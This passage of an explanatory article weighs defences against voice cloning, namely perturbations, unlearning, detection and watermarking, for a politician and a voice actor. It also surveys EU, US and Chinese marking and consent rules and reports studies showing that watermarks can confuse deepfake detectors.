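Perturbations can do little to protect a politician who already has years of unperturbed recordings of speeches online. Unlearning is more useful in this case than in the family scam, because a hosted service can block a well-known voice without waiting for a request and has plenty of public recordings to use. But the attacker can still use an open model.

Detection and watermarking do better than prevention when the clip is a suspected fake of a politician. Journalists and platforms have the file, so they can run several detectors on it and compare the clip with the politician's schedule. A valid watermark from a known generator is strong evidence that the clip is synthetic. But a fake released the night before an election can reach voters before anyone examines it.

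An opponent could also add a watermark to a genuine recording so that an embarrassing statement looks fake. Müller and Debus cite attacks that replaced a legitimate mark with a forged one almost every time. A mark is therefore more convincing if the company that generated the clip can confirm it from its own records.

### A voice actor's recordings

A voice actor's client already has hours of the actor's clean studio recordings, and may train a model on them without permission. A passive detector can show that an advertisement is synthetic, but not whose recordings the client used or whether the actor agreed. Adding a protective perturbation would spoil the recordings the client is paying for. Unlearning stops a cooperating service from cloning the actor, but it doesn't stop a client from training a model privately.

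Here a watermark in the actor's recordings could be more useful than one added by the generator. *LambdaMark* (2026) aims for a mark that a model picks up during fine-tuning and reproduces in its own speech, so that the actor can show where the voice came from. The mark has to survive the training and any attempt to remove it before or afterwards. It gives the actor evidence for a claim against the client, but doesn't prevent the misuse.

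### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The marking must be robust only as far as is technically feasible. Those who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from these. The version adopted in 2024 set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to mark their output.

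California's AI Transparency Act, with the same starting date, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in synthetic audio and offer a free detection tool. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require a hidden label in the file's metadata and, for synthetic speech that could mislead people, an audible or visible notice. They encourage watermarks in the sound itself but don't require them. Metadata is a weak substitute for such watermarks because audio processing easily strips it, as Wen and colleagues note.

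Marking a clone doesn't make it lawful to copy the voice. The AI Act's marking rules don't require the imitated person's consent; data protection law and national law govern that. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice against unauthorised commercial use, including simulations, and can also apply to people who distribute tools made mainly for such copying. In California, a contract term that lets a digital replica replace a performer's work is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated for the performer. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the robocall law, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. These rules give the voice actor a possible claim, but a scammer who already breaks fraud law is unlikely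 to add a watermark.

### Can the defences be combined?

As watermarking becomes routine, it could make passive detectors worse. Müller and Debus trained one detector on unmarked synthetic speech and another on watermarked synthetic speech, using unmarked real speech for both. The second detector learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a fake. It missed 80% of fakes without a watermark, compared with 37% for the first detector, and flagged 58% of real recordings once they carried the watermark, compared with 0.3%.

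A commercial detector showed a milder version of the problem. Adding Resemble AI's watermark to 100 real recordings raised the number the detector flagged as fake from 4 to 13, though it still caught nearly all fakes, marked or not. Müller, who is affiliated with Resemble AI, and Debus found that the detector stopped relying on the mark when they trained it on marked and unmarked copies of both real and synthetic speech.

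Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, report that adding WavMark hurt even detectors that had not learned this shortcut. Equal error rates rose from 2–11% to 29–31% on one older dataset but mostly changed little on three more varied ones. Oddly, the error rates of seven very different detectors ended up within two percentage points of one another on the older dataset. A common cause, such as how the marked files were prepared, may explain part of the increase.

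Protective perturbations might cause more false alarms in deepfake detectors than watermarks do, because they are much louder. According to Yong and colleagues' figures, speech carries about 7,000 times as much energy as WavMark's signal, but only 6 to 60 times as much as SafeSpeech's perturbation. RoVo may be the riskiest, since it regenerates the whole recording with a neural codec and could leave the traces that detectors look for. If a politician protected a genuine speech this way, a detector might label it fake. None of these studies tested detectors on protected recordings.

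A perturbation in the reference clip is unlikely to disturb the generator's watermark, because the generator adds its mark to new audio. A hosted service can therefore accept protected clips, block opted-out voices and mark everything it produces. If an actor puts both a perturbation and a watermark in the same recording, each could weaken the other. The two also aren't independent safeguards, since one pass through a neural codec or a purifier might remove both.
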